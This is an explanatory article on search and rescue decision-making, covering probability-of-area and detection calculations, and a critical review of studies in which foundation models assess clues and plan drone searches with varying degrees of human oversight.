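# Foundation Models and Field Decisions in Search and Rescue: Reliability and Safeguards

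## How searches are run and where foundation models enter

Search and rescue means finding people who are missing or in distress and bringing them to safety. On land, police forces, park services and volunteer teams do this work, searching on foot, with dogs, from helicopters and now often with small drones. Engineers have begun to connect those drones to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. A large language model takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can describe a photograph or answer a question about it. Both can deal with things no programmer foresaw, such as a pair of cracked glasses on a rock, but they are also prone to hallucination, which is fluent output that neither the input nor the facts support. For example, a model might describe a name tag on a backpack when the photograph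 shows none.

Most of the decisions a foundation model could usefully make in a search are older than the models. Search planning, even for a single missing hiker, draws on a mathematical theory that grew out of Bernard Koopman's operations research in the Second World War and on statistics about how lost people behave.

### From the first report to the first teams

Suppose a hiker parks at a trailhead in the morning, plans to walk to a lake and back, and has not come home by nightfall. A relative calls the police. The search coordinator, who decides where teams and aircraft go, has to judge how urgent the case is. The coordinator asks about the hiker's age, health, clothing and experience, and checks the weather. In New Zealand, the coordinator enters the answers in a scoring form, where a lower total means a more urgent case. The *Land Search and Rescue Response Guidelines* (2020), a checklist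 from the country's search and rescue body, NZSAR, call for an immediate response to a total of 11 to 18. A total of 19 to 27 calls for a measured response, in which teams stand by while someone leaves a note on the car and checks the most hazardous spots. From 28 to 41, the coordinator keeps investigating. Some cases, such as an avalanche burial, may need an urgent response whatever the score.

The coordinator also needs a place to start. The last known point is the last place the hiker is reliably known to have been, which at this stage is the parked car. Robert Koester's *Lost Person Behavior*, a widely used search handbook, applies that term only to places established by a clue and calls a place established by a witness the point last seen. Both points can move during a search, but the initial planning point, from which planners measure distances, does not.

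A lost-person profile uses statistics from past cases to estimate how far, and which way, a similar person tends to go from the planning point. Planners choose the profile by dbS Productions' order of priority, which puts mental state first, then age if the person is 15 or younger, then activity, so a walker with dementia counts as a dementia case and not as a hiker. Each profile gives the distances within which searchers found 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent of earlier subjects, along with the kind of terrain, the distance from the nearest trail or other linear feature, the hours people kept moving and the share who survived. The National Search and Rescue Committee's *Land Search and Rescue Addendum* (2011), the official guidance for US federal agencies, includes a sample profile for dementia. In temperate mountains, searchers found half of the 95 people in that profile within 0.8 kilometres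 of the planning point and 95 percent within 8.3 kilometres.

The figures come from the International Search and Rescue Incident Database (ISRID). The project began in 2002 with a grant from the US Department of Agriculture, and the first edition combined records from seven countries. Contributors sent records in whatever format they already used, and the project team merged them. According to dbS Productions, a case qualified only if a search and rescue organisation took part and somebody recorded it formally. The team left out duplicates, press reports and people's own accounts of getting lost.

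Koester's (2023) slide lecture *Lost Person Behavior* lists 3,837 cases involving hikers, its largest category. Koester multiplies the numbers of subject categories, ecological regions, terrains, age brackets, seasons and other factors to get 4.9 million combinations, and asks for 30 cases in each, which would take nearly 150 million searches. A lost-person profile is therefore always an average over people and places that differ from the case at hand, and it can mislead in unusual country. *Spatial Patterns and Environmental Drivers of Search And Rescue Incidents*, a study of Yosemite National Park, raises this objection to applying global averages among the park's granite walls. Local studies can fill some of the gap. In a thesis on Yosemite, Doke found that lost hikers most often tried to reorient themselves by following a route, which is a reason to search along trails and streams before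 open forest.

The first teams go out before anyone has drawn a detailed map. NZSAR's initial tasks include securing the last known point, searching a circle of about 300 metres around it, posting people where the hiker might walk out of the area, and moving fast along the intended route with attention to its decision points. These are the places where walkers go wrong, which Koester described to the University of Virginia, in *Meet the World’s Preeminent Expert in Lost Person Behavior, a Double Hoo*, as spots where the trail becomes confusing, such as junctions, animal tracks and sharp turns.

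*Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models* (Sava, Twardy and colleagues, 2015) reports that standard first tasks quickly resolve over 90 percent of searches and that the chance of success drops substantially after 24 hours. According to the National Search and Rescue Committee, 81 percent of missing people are located within 12 hours and 95 percent within 24 hours. Delaying a search to improve the plan can therefore be a mistake. The handbook describes a search in which more than 100 searchers waited in a staging area for four hours while managers finished their investigation and drew up a formal search area. Once teams went out, a simple quick search soon located the missing young person.

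### Probability of area, detection and success

The first tasks find most missing people, but not our hiker. On the second morning the coordinator divides the terrain into areas and gives each a probability of area (POA), the estimated chance that the hiker is in it. (International manuals call this probability of containment.) The estimates combine the profile, the terrain, the competing accounts of what may have happened, and the judgement of the people in the command post. They are subjective, and how planners elicit them matters. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003) criticises a once popular method in which each planner graded areas by letter from "very likely" to "very unlikely", because nobody could tell how many times more likely an A was than a D, and the calculations that follow need those proportions.

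Probability of detection, or POD, is the chance that searchers would notice the hiker if the hiker were in the area they search. It rises with search coverage, C, which is the total length of track the searchers walk, times the width of ground they effectively sweep, divided by the size of the area. The usual formula is

POD = 1 − e^(−C)

The Committee's manual gives an example in which 20 searchers, moving at half a mile an hour for five hours, walk a combined 50 miles. If they effectively sweep a strip 0.02 miles (about 32 metres) wide and the search area is one square mile, coverage (C) is 1 and the probability of detection (POD) is 63 percent. Doubling the effort raises POD only to 86 percent.

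Neither number alone gives the chance of a find. A perfect search of the wrong valley finds nobody. The probability of success, POS, is the product:

POS = POA × POD

Say there are two areas, the valley along the trail with a POA of 60 percent and the ridge beyond the lake with a POA of 40 percent. The available teams can search either one with a POD of 75 percent. The POS is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45 percent for the valley and 0.40 × 0.75 = 30 percent for the ridge. The teams search the valley and find nothing.

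That result is evidence too. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) calls it a "negative clue". The hiker may still be in the valley, overlooked, but this is now less likely, and the ridge has become more likely although nobody has set foot on it. Bayes' rule gives the new values. For the searched area,

new POA = POA × (1 − POD) ÷ (1 − POA × POD)

and for every other area,

new POA = old POA ÷ (1 − POA × POD)

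where the POA and POD in the divisor belong to the area just searched. The divisor is the chance, before the search, that it would find nothing: here 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

| Area | Before the search | After, not rescaled | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley (searched) | 60% | 15% | 27% |
| Ridge (not searched) | 40% | 40% | 73% |

Cooper and colleagues recommend working with the middle column. Its proportions are the same as in the last column, the sums are easier, and its total preserves information that is lost in rescaling. That total has fallen from 100 to 55 percent, which means the search so far had a 45 percent chance of succeeding. Searching the ridge now would add 30 points to that chance, while a second pass through the valley would add 11. If the ridge search also finds nothing, 25 percent remains, and the planners should start to question their assumptions.

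All of this assumes that the hiker stays put. If the hiker may still be walking, the Committee tells planners to re-estimate the probabilities for each search period, because the hiker might have entered a valley that was empty earlier. It also assumes that the hiker is in one of the two areas, which would be wrong if, for example, the hiker had accepted a lift home from a stranger.

### Clues, redirection and the decision to stop

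While the teams are moving to the ridge, a drone photographs a blue backpack beside a stream some way off. The coordinator has to work out what it means and whether to divert anyone. For *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*, Hart, Steane and colleagues (2023) asked five members of British mountain rescue teams how they would handle a sighting like this in a hypothetical drone search. They would check the sighting before moving any team. They would compare its distance from the last known location with how far the missing person could have walked, and they might rule out a sighting too far away for someone elderly. They would use trees in the picture to judge size. They would look at the drone's remaining battery and at who was free, and then the search manager would decide what to do. They also said they would probably not take an automated detection at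 face value. Five volunteers' answers about one hypothetical case are weak evidence for how teams work in general, but the order of the steps matches the New Zealand checklist, in which planners assess a clue's significance, relevance and corroboration before they reallocate POA.

If the backpack is the hiker's, the place where it was found becomes the new last known point, and much of the probability for the hiker's location shifts toward it. According to the handbook, solid clues often lead to rapid finds.

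In practice, command posts work less tidily than the formulas suggest. In its review of earlier research, *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) describes commanders who plan and replan in cycles, choose a timely and workable option over the best one, and share authority within a small team. Software that offers a single optimal answer is poorly suited to this way of working.

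The last decision is when to stop. A high cumulative POS without a find can mean that the hiker is somewhere else, or that searchers cannot detect the hiker where they are looking. In either case, the Committee asks planners to re-examine their information first. It offers indicators for suspending a search but no rule. NZSAR's considerations include the overall probability of success, the hiker's chances of still being alive, searcher safety, the family's wishes and consultation with the coroner. The coordinating authority makes the final decision. The handbook says planners have suspended too many searches after a day or two because they felt the person must have left the area, though they had done little to check.

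### Three roles for a model

A foundation model could take part in nearly all of these decisions. It could read the relative's statement and estimate urgency, assess the backpack, propose the next area to search, or rank tasks for the drones. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, uses a photograph of a clue to propose a search area. The drone that found the clue may then search that area, the task may join a queue for the whole fleet, or the system may ask a human operator.

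How much harm a wrong proposal can do depends on what has to happen before it takes effect:

- **The model recommends.** The proposal to search the stream appears on the coordinator's screen, and nothing moves until the coordinator approves it.
- **The model acts unless a person objects.** The drone turns towards the stream after, say, 30 seconds, and the coordinator can cancel. Silence counts as consent.
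- **The model acts alone.** The drone goes, and the coordinator learns of it from the map.

Each successive role gives the coordinator less authority, but the roles are less distinct in practice than on paper. A coordinator with six teams on the radio may never see the 30-second notice. One who approves every recommendation out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence, has in effect let the model act alone. A system can also use different roles for different decisions, since sending a drone 400 metres off its path is easy to reverse and calling off a search may not be.

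### Inappropriate decisions and the two kinds of error

A model's decision is inappropriate if a competent coordinator with the same information would not have made it. The outcome is not part of the test, because it depends partly on luck. Searching the valley first was a sound decision, even though the teams had a 55 percent chance of finding nothing and did find nothing. Suppose they had then searched the valley again, with no new clue and the ridge still unsearched, for a POS of 11 percent when 30 percent was available. That decision would have been inappropriate even if they had found the hiker.

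Search theory supports separating whether a plan was appropriate from whether its probabilities were accurate. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows by example that a plan can be optimal under the planner's own probabilities without maximizing the true chance of detection. Planners never have the true probabilities. If a later clue shows that the valley deserved a probability of 20 percent rather than 60, planners following the Coast Guard's guide recompute the earlier figures, which corrects the probability map but does not make the original choice inappropriate.

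The definition leaves some room for argument because competent coordinators disagree. New Zealand's guidelines suggest considering the scenario most dangerous to the missing person, so a coordinator could defend sending the first teams to an exposed ridge with a 30 percent chance of containing the person instead of a sheltered valley with a 45 percent chance. A fair standard therefore has to accept a range of decisions and reject those outside it. It also has to consider more than physical safety because, as Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues point out, a plan can be entirely safe to fly and still be wrong for the mission, for instance if it contradicts the evidence or wastes scarce aircraft.

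A model can make two kinds of error with a clue like the backpack. It can miss a lead by dismissing a genuine clue, or it can cause a wasted redirection by sending a drone or a team after a clue that has nothing to do with the hiker. A wasted redirection uses battery and time and keeps the drone from searching elsewhere, but the loss is limited and somebody soon notices it. A missed lead may never be noticed, and the search continues in the wrong place while the hiker's chance of survival falls. In the Committee's dementia figures, 95 percent of people located within 24 hours were alive, against 77 percent of those found later and 60 percent of those missing for more than 48 hours. The last two groups are small, at 79 and 30 cases, and the figures for hikers will differ, but there is little doubt that survival falls with time.

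The confidence a model needs before acting on a clue depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed lead does harm L and a wasted redirection does harm W, following a clue is worthwhile on average when the chance that it is genuine exceeds W ÷ (W + L). If a miss were nine times as harmful, that threshold would be 10 percent, and a model that followed only clues more likely than not to be genuine would be far too cautious. No agency publishes such a ratio, and it would shift within a single search. With one drone in the air and an hour of daylight left, W is large. It is larger still if the coordinator accepts a stranger's backpack as the hiker's, because the last known point then moves to the stream, the probabilities shift with it, and every later task starts from the wrong place.

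## What model decisions could gain in speed, workload and coverage

The first argument for delegating decisions to a model is that it could save time. Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues (2021), in *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*, put survivability for people with Alzheimer's disease at 54 percent after 24 hours in the wilderness. A busy coordinator may need 20 minutes to get to the photograph of the backpack. A model could assess it at once and turn the drone towards the stream while it still has battery.

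Drones also take more pictures than people can look at carefully. *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026) reports that the Red Cross in Norway took part in nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025. Members of the Croatian mountain rescue service search high-resolution drone photographs for a person or a usable trace, work that *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues) calls "drawn out" and "tiresome".

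Steering several drones is another bottleneck. Suppose a coordinator wants two drones to check a collapsed building with a red roof for signs of life and a third to relay radio signals. According to *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the operator has to find the building's coordinates, plan a route around obstacles for each drone, switch on the thermal cameras, set the relay's position and altitude, and then watch all three drones. A language model could turn the spoken order into a flight plan.

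Older detection software is also limited to finding what somebody specified beforehand. Loc8, a program described in Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*, looks for clusters of pixels in a given colour, such as orange if the missing climber reportedly wore an orange jacket. This works only if the report is right, and police officers told Zhou and colleagues that witnesses are unreliable about colours, especially when distinguishing green from blue and purple from red. A detector trained only on people would miss the backpack, whereas a vision-language model could relate it to what the hiker was carrying.

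Most of these gains do not require the model to decide anything. For example, software that reduces thousands of photographs to a few dozen saves hours, but a person still makes the decision. Evidence that people work better with a model's help therefore does not show that the model could decide without them. Showing that would require researchers to let the model's proposals take effect uncorrected and count how many were inappropriate.

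### Searches in which software led to a find

The best documented case is a rescue in south-east Poland in June 2021. A 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, a previous stroke and trouble moving had been outdoors for more than 24 hours. Rescuers ran 782 drone photographs from four flights through SARUAV, a program whose neural network marks people in pictures taken from almost straight above. An analyst checked the program's 81 hits. The man was among the 32 from one flight, and rescuers reached him alive and in stable condition.

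For that flight, the computation took 1 minute 50 seconds and the analyst's check 2 minutes 15 seconds. For all four flights together, copying the files, running the program and checking the hits took less than 28 minutes. But four and a half hours passed between the first use of the program and the find, so even instant image analysis would have saved only a small part of that time. Niedzielski and colleagues think the drones and software probably contributed significantly to the rescue. That is plausible, though a single case cannot show how long the teams on foot would have taken without them. On ten other flights, the software detected 67 of the 70 people in the photographs. That is a good detection rate, but the task involves no judgement about where to search.

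A recovery on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Italian Alps, got far more press. A 64-year-old climber disappeared there in September 2024, and rescuers searched with helicopters, drones and dogs until snow covered the mountain in October. On 29 July 2025, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, drones took 2,600 photographs of 183 hectares in five hours. Software that recognises colours and shapes analysed them in an afternoon and flagged a patch of red pixels, which turned out to be the dead climber's helmet.

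People made the decisions at each step. They chose the north face because of data from the climber's phone. A member of the drone team quoted in NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* said that after the software flagged the red pixels, rescuers got up at four in the morning to fly back and check whether they were the helmet. The rescuers then sent photographs and measurements to the coordination centre, which dispatched the helicopter, according to the same account. ExplorersWeb says viewing the photographs by eye would have taken weeks or months, which may be too high an estimate. At five minutes per photograph, five people would need about 43 hours, which is still far too long if the climber is alive. The drones had also covered ground too dangerous for searchers on foot.

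In June 2026, the New South Wales fire service credited a drone "equipped with Artificial Intelligence" with finding two overdue hikers in Australia's Snowy Mountains (Fire and Rescue NSW, 2026). Police, who ran the search, had asked for the drone, and its operator went to a command post to fly a grid. A grid is a fixed pattern, so flying one doesn't require a model to choose where to look next.

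A fair estimate of what a model adds to a search would compare it with a drone and a trained observer, not with a search on foot, because it is easy to credit AI with what the aircraft did. Wirtz (2026) reports that in November 2026 officials in Prescott Valley, Arizona, credited drone technology with finding two missing boys in less than 30 minutes. When a drone located missing tourists at night in Greece, the Civil Protection Knowledge Network (2026) attributed the result to the thermal cameras and the operators' experience.

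### A language model plans for a swarm

Ji and colleagues gave a model a larger role. In their system, LLM-CRF, the operator speaks an order or marks up an image. Qwen-14B-Chat, a small language model from 2023, turns the order into a structured record of the task, target, priority, constraints and place. The model then assigns work to each drone, puts the tasks in order and writes the code to fly them. To do this, it uses worked examples of earlier plans and a knowledge base of drone specifications, search tactics and software commands. The operator sees a summary, the model's reasoning and the code, and must confirm the plan before any drone flies. If the operator rejects the plan, the objection becomes a constraint on the next one.

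Ten drone operators (three experts, four intermediates and three novices) tried four ways of working in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials in all. Each mission had three drones. One mapped obstacles from high up, one flew low with an infrared camera to find between one and five motionless survivors, and one kept up the radio link. A mission succeeded only if it met every objective and broke none of five rules:

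- No drone could hit an obstacle.
- No drone could enter a zone of strong wind.
- The search drone had to stay above 50 metres over unmapped ground.
- The mapping and search drones had to stay within 400 metres of the relay.
- The relay had to stay within 1,000 metres of the base.

In the manual condition, operators wrote and debugged the mission code in Python. Under direct model control, Qwen-14B-Chat wrote the code without the knowledge base or worked examples. The system without feedback had both but flew its first plan with no human check, and the full system added that check.

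| | Manual | Direct model control | System without feedback | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeeded | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Search coverage (share of ground searched) | 94.8% | 71.3% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The researchers suggest that direct control failed so often because the code generally contained logical errors or ignored unstated dependencies, such as mapping an area before flying low over it. The scoring magnified these errors because one broken rule failed the whole mission, even though the drones still found more than two-thirds of the survivors. A plan with a 64 percent chance of keeping each of five rules, independently, would keep all five only 11 percent of the time, since 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11. Qwen-14B-Chat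 is also far weaker than the models of 2026, so its 11 percent success rate is a poor guide to how a current model would perform unaided. The jump from 11 to 62 percent is more informative, because the underlying model was the same and the main change was the knowledge available to it.

Without a human check, 38 percent of missions failed. In 19 percent of trials a drone ran into a wind zone, in 12 percent the relay was badly placed and the link broke, and in 7 percent the route-finding went wrong among complex obstacles. The wind zones appeared at random after the first minute, so no planner could have avoided them in advance. Those missions failed because nobody revised the plans, not because the plans were inappropriate when the model made them. The relay and routing errors are more likely to be inappropriate decisions.

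When operators flagged a problem, the system replanned successfully in 97 percent of cases. For example, an operator who received a weather alert might tell the system to avoid the northwest quadrant. The percentage covers only flagged plans, so it doesn't measure how reliably operators notice that a plan needs correcting.

The full system was 64 percent faster than manual control, but manual control meant programming, and search coordinators don't direct drones that way. Operators who draw a search area on a map in ordinary flight-planning software would be a fairer comparison, and they would probably need much less than 22 minutes. The seven-point lead in success rate over manual control could be chance, because it is small and each condition had only 100 trials, run by the same ten people.

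The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Ji and colleagues report that workload fell by 42.9 percent from manual control to the full system, but the scores fell from 71.2 to 28.3, which is 42.9 points, or 60 percent. They also contradict themselves about how the human check affects workload. In their results table, the full system has a lower workload score than the version without the check, but in their discussion the two scores are swapped and the check adds to the workload. The abstract matches the table. If the table is right, operators found correcting plans less taxing than having no say, perhaps because it is frustrating to watch a mission fail.

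The operators knew the disaster zone from the start, and the survivors were stationary sources of heat. Nobody had to judge whether a backpack belonged to the hiker or choose between searching a valley and a ridge. The experiment therefore supports letting a model turn an order into a flight plan that a person confirms, but it did not test whether a model can decide what to order.

### Lighter work and better decisions

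Some researchers have mainly measured how the work feels to operators. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026), seven people monitored a simulated drone on a mission to triage casualties (sort them by urgency), once with the standard control screens and once with added guidance from a vision-language model, which the paper does not name. The task lasted about five minutes, after five minutes of training. On a scale from 1 to 5, average mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 with the guidance, effort from 2.43 to 1.43 and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86. Participants rated their trust in the assistant at 4.64 and the clarity of its messages at 4.50.

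A study of seven people can reveal a large, consistent effect, but it is far too small to show how often an assistant is wrong. If the assistant made no difference, all seven people would lean the same way by chance one time in 64, and at least six of the seven would do so one time in eight. Even seven correct decisions out of seven would be compatible with an error rate of up to 35 percent. The high trust score is good news only if the assistant is reliable, and Saha and colleagues did not measure whether decisions were correct. They advise caution because of the small sample, and they had not yet built the component meant to check plans against safety limits.

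Radio traffic also adds to workload. *CLEAR-Command* (Doula, Bohlender and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe radio messages and GPT-4 to summarise them and keep a list of open and finished tasks. In a preliminary comparison, four experts rated GPT-4 at 5 out of 5 for identifying tasks, higher than three versions of Meta's Llama 3, but at only 3.25 for handling jargon, slightly lower than all three.

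In the main test, participants (13 according to the abstract, ten according to the test description) listened to a real exchange between firefighters and wrote down the tasks assigned in it. With CLEAR-Command, they found this easier and felt more confident that their lists were complete and accurate. GPT-4 also scored these lists as more correct, but participants had GPT-4's own task list to work from, so the scoring could have favoured its phrasing or missed an error it tends to make. The firefighters in the recording had already made the decisions, and the system kept track of them. This is useful and fairly low-risk, since CLEAR-Command keeps the recordings and transcripts and a coordinator can go back to them.

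### What search professionals ask for

Zhou and colleagues held focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia and asked how they might use ground robots to look for missing people in towns. The officers said commanders often cannot find enough people to search several zones at once, and a lieutenant said that "even small reductions in workload matter". They also described difficulty keeping scattered teams informed each time the plan changes. Searchers on the ground get tired, which makes them more likely to miss something.

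The researchers concluded from these discussions that robots should take over repetitive work, such as sweeping an area again or patrolling pavements and the edges of water. Officers would then have more time to interview families, coordinate units and negotiate access to property. The robots would have to be cheap to maintain and usable without technical training, because a machine that needs constant attention would add to officers' workload. The officers had no such fleet to try, so the discussions are evidence of what they expect to need, not of how well robots would meet that need.

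The researchers also think AI could help with planning by ranking places to search, suggesting that a team search an area again, or proposing to move people elsewhere. They want officers to treat its output as leads they can accept, edit or dismiss. Each suggestion should state what changed, which evidence prompted the change and what remains uncertain, and the software should record who approved it and when, because a commander may later have to explain why a team left one area for another.

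## From a detected object to a proposed search task

The photograph of the blue backpack goes through several steps before it can change where a drone flies, and a mistake at one step becomes an input to the next. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame built a Clue Analysis Pipeline in which each step produces its own output, so a reader can trace an error through the steps. GPT-4o (also written "GPT-4.0" in the paper) handles every step after detection. Processing a clue took about 12 seconds in the researchers' tests.

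In the worked example, a drone searching for an elderly man finds a pair of broken glasses. The man wears glasses, an orange sweater, blue plaid trousers and gym shoes.

| Stage | Input | Retrieved guidance | Output for the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Drone video | None | One image frame and its position |
| Caption | The frame | None | Broken glasses with a cracked lens, on a rock |
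| Relevance | Caption, description of the man | Up to five entries on relevance | "High", with a rationale |
| Search task | Relevance, rationale, terrain around the clue | Five entries on planning | Trail-10, Trail-11, Lake-5 |
| Triage | Caption, relevance, weather, state of the drones, last known point, elapsed time | Five entries on triage | Send the task to the drone pool |

### From image to caption

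The drone carries YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector that draws boxes around whatever seems to match the object names a user types in, without separate training for each kind of object. When it finds a possible clue, the system estimates the clue's position and picks one representative frame. It then places the clue on a map that combines satellite images with public data on elevation, water, forest, roads and trails. The map divides the region into named areas such as Trail-10. If the system placed a clue on the wrong side of a stream, the planner would get a different list of neighbouring areas to choose from.

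The captioner then describes what the object is, where it is and what condition it is in. No later stage receives the image, so if the caption leaves out that the glasses are a child's size, the relevance stage can't take the size into account, and if the caption includes a name tag that isn't there, the relevance stage will treat the tag as a fact. The caption also has no confidence score, so a guess about a blurred shape looks the same as a clear observation.

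Models newer than GPT-4o still make mistakes with drone images. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about such images. The best overall, Gemini-3.5-flash, scored 94 percent at identifying an object and its visible attributes when the question pointed to the object, close to the human score of 98 percent. When it had to explain something in the scene by combining several details, it scored 76 percent, against 97 percent for people. On questions about direction and relative position, no general-purpose model scored above 36.4 percent, compared with 96 percent for people and 25 percent for guessing. These figures probably understate performance on ordinary pictures, because the researchers discarded questions that most of a set of small models could answer. The 22 models also did not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

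Wu and colleagues also covered up key details in some of the images. On questions that paired an ordinary photograph with a thermal one, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 4.7 points lower with four key details hidden than with no images at all, apparently because the rest of the scene misled it. This is a concern for a pipeline that reduces a photograph to one sentence, since a model that has lost the important detail may draw a confident conclusion from what is left.

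### Rating the clue's relevance

Before the model rates a clue, software searches a library of search and rescue advice for the entries closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. According to one entry retrieved for the glasses, a clue is more likely to be relevant if it closely matches the missing person's known clothing or belongings. The model rated the glasses "High" on a five-level scale from "None" to "Very High". Its rationale was that they matched the man's description and lay beside a dirt path he could have taken.

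The printed caption mentions a rock but no path. Judging by the inputs shown, the model added the path itself, though the path may have been visible in the photograph or the example may be abridged. The addition may have influenced the proposed search, because the task planner receives the rationale and two of the three areas it proposed were trails. The planner also receives a list of nearby terrain, which could have given it a good reason to choose the trails. A coordinator who saw only the output couldn't tell whether the choice came from the terrain list or the added path.

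A wrong rating can also weaken a later safeguard. The pipeline's external check compares the proposed task with a map of where the missing person could be. Any clue rated "Medium" or higher changes that map before the comparison, so a stranger's glasses rated "High" would make a search around them look better supported.

The rating can also change from one run to the next. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, an earlier system from the same group that used GPT-4o in its simulations. The researchers showed a language model an AI-generated picture of a damaged blue bicycle wedged between rocks. When they asked about signs of a lost cyclist, the model correctly pointed to the bicycle. They then added that the cyclist had been riding a red bike and asked twice whether this one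 was relevant. The model answered yes once, because the damage suggested an accident despite the different colour, and no the other time, because the bicycle was blue and black, had thinner tyres and lacked the features of a mountain bike.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues count the "yes" answer as the error. But both answers referred to a red *mountain* bike when the question had mentioned only a red bike, so the answer they count as correct rested partly on an invented detail. It is also not obvious that a coordinator should dismiss a wrecked bicycle in the wilderness because of its colour, since police in Virginia have warned that witnesses report colours badly. A rating of "Low" or "Medium" with a request for a closer look would be easier to defend than either answer.

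Two answers about one picture show that contradictions happen, but not how often. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues set it to a low value, 0.2, to make the pipeline more consistent. A low temperature makes a model more likely to give the same answer when asked again, whether or not that answer is correct.

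### From relevance to a search task

The planner can propose searching only named areas, either inside them, such as in part of a forest, or along their edges, such as on a riverbank. It draws its advice from the same kind of library. CAIRN's version held 73 entries. One recommends searching along the trail, mainly downhill, if someone finds the person's belongings on a trail. Another recommends quickly sending drones to search the water and shoreline if a clue is in water. Rules like these can magnify a small error in the caption. If the captioner describes a hat on wet gravel as floating in a lake, the model may retrieve the advice about water and propose sending drones over the lake while the hiker is on the path beside it.

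The planner's options don't include taking a closer look at the object. The mountain rescuers Hart and colleagues interviewed would have done that first, and it would often be easy because the drone that took the photograph is usually still nearby.

The triage stage then sends the task to the drone that found the clue, to the fleet's pool or to an operator. If the task goes to an operator, the drone continues its current task while it waits for a reply, so it may have to fly back if the reply is slow. The triage stage sent the task for the glasses to the pool.

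The triage inputs the paper describes do not include the planner's list of areas. If that description is complete, the model decides whether a person should review a task without knowing what the task is. The example's weather data also combine snow with a hot temperature, yet the triage stage still returned an assignment. The contradiction is probably a slip in an invented example, but an ordinary program could have rejected the data before the model saw them. The model is also poorly placed to catch its own earlier errors, because the triage stage receives the relevance rating as a plain label, without the image.

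### How well the pipeline recognised clues

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the pipeline on ten vignettes, each a written case describing one decision. For each of five US regions where real searches had taken place, they used one vignette based on a news report of a missing person and one hypothetical vignette. They varied each vignette by distorting the clue's image, replacing the clue with an irrelevant one, changing the drones or the weather, or moving the clue far from the last known point. Two team members who had built neither the pipeline nor its external check wrote the tests.

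| | Rated relevant | Rated not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant clue | 47 | 3 |
| Irrelevant clue | 0 | 10 |

The pipeline was right in 57 of 60 cases, or 95 percent, and recognised 94 percent of the relevant clues. That is a good result for a 2024 model, but the test was easier than it might appear. The irrelevant clues included an old boot in a search for a three-year-old girl, which hardly anyone would mistake for hers. A stranger's backpack in the same colour as the hiker's would be a much harder test of whether the pipeline redirects the search needlessly.

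The 50 relevant cases are also less varied than they look. The relevance stage receives only the caption and the description of the missing person, so changing a drone's battery, the weather or the clue's coordinates doesn't affect it. If those variants reused the original photograph, as the paper's description of them suggests, the pipeline judged about 20 different pictures of relevant clues, some of them several times. Seven tests for each of ten vignettes would also make 70, but the researchers report 60 without explaining why.

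The three misses came from two vignettes. In one, a bird flew in front of the clue and hid most of it. The captioner works from a single frame, so it could not use the video from a second later, when the bird would probably have gone. Sending the captioner three or four frames would be an easy fix.

In the other vignette, the pipeline failed to identify campfire smoke as significant. The missing person was a hiker with a purple jacket, orange goggles and a large black backpack, and smoke matches none of these. To a human searcher, smoke above the trees may mean that someone is keeping warm or signalling. The researchers suggest adding guidance about smoke to the library. This would probably fix the problem for smoke but not for other clues missing from the library, and the main reason to use a foundation model is that nobody can list every possible clue in advance.

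Smoke was the original clue in that vignette, so it probably appeared in several of its variants. At least one of the three misses was the bird, so at most two were smoke. The pipeline may therefore have rated the same smoke relevant in some runs and irrelevant in others, as it did with the bicycle.

The system shows rejected clues to the operator, who can choose to review them. An operator with time to look could then reconsider the smoke.

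### The detector that feeds the pipeline

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the photograph of the clue. The 94 percent figure therefore applies only to clues that a detector has already found, and finding small objects from the air is difficult. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five open-vocabulary detectors, without extra training, on 3,592 aerial images with 80 kinds of object. The best, OWLv2, had a false positive rate of 69 percent and an F1 score of 27.6 percent (F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct). Cutting the list of category names from 80 to an average of 3.2 improved performance 15-fold, which suggests that the detectors struggled mainly to tell the categories apart.

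*Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that detectors trained on a fixed set of categories clearly outperform open-vocabulary detectors on those categories, especially on a dataset made up mostly of small targets seen from the air. But a fixed-category detector finds only what its developers chose, so a team looking for gloves or a tent may have to use an open-vocabulary detector despite its weaker performance.

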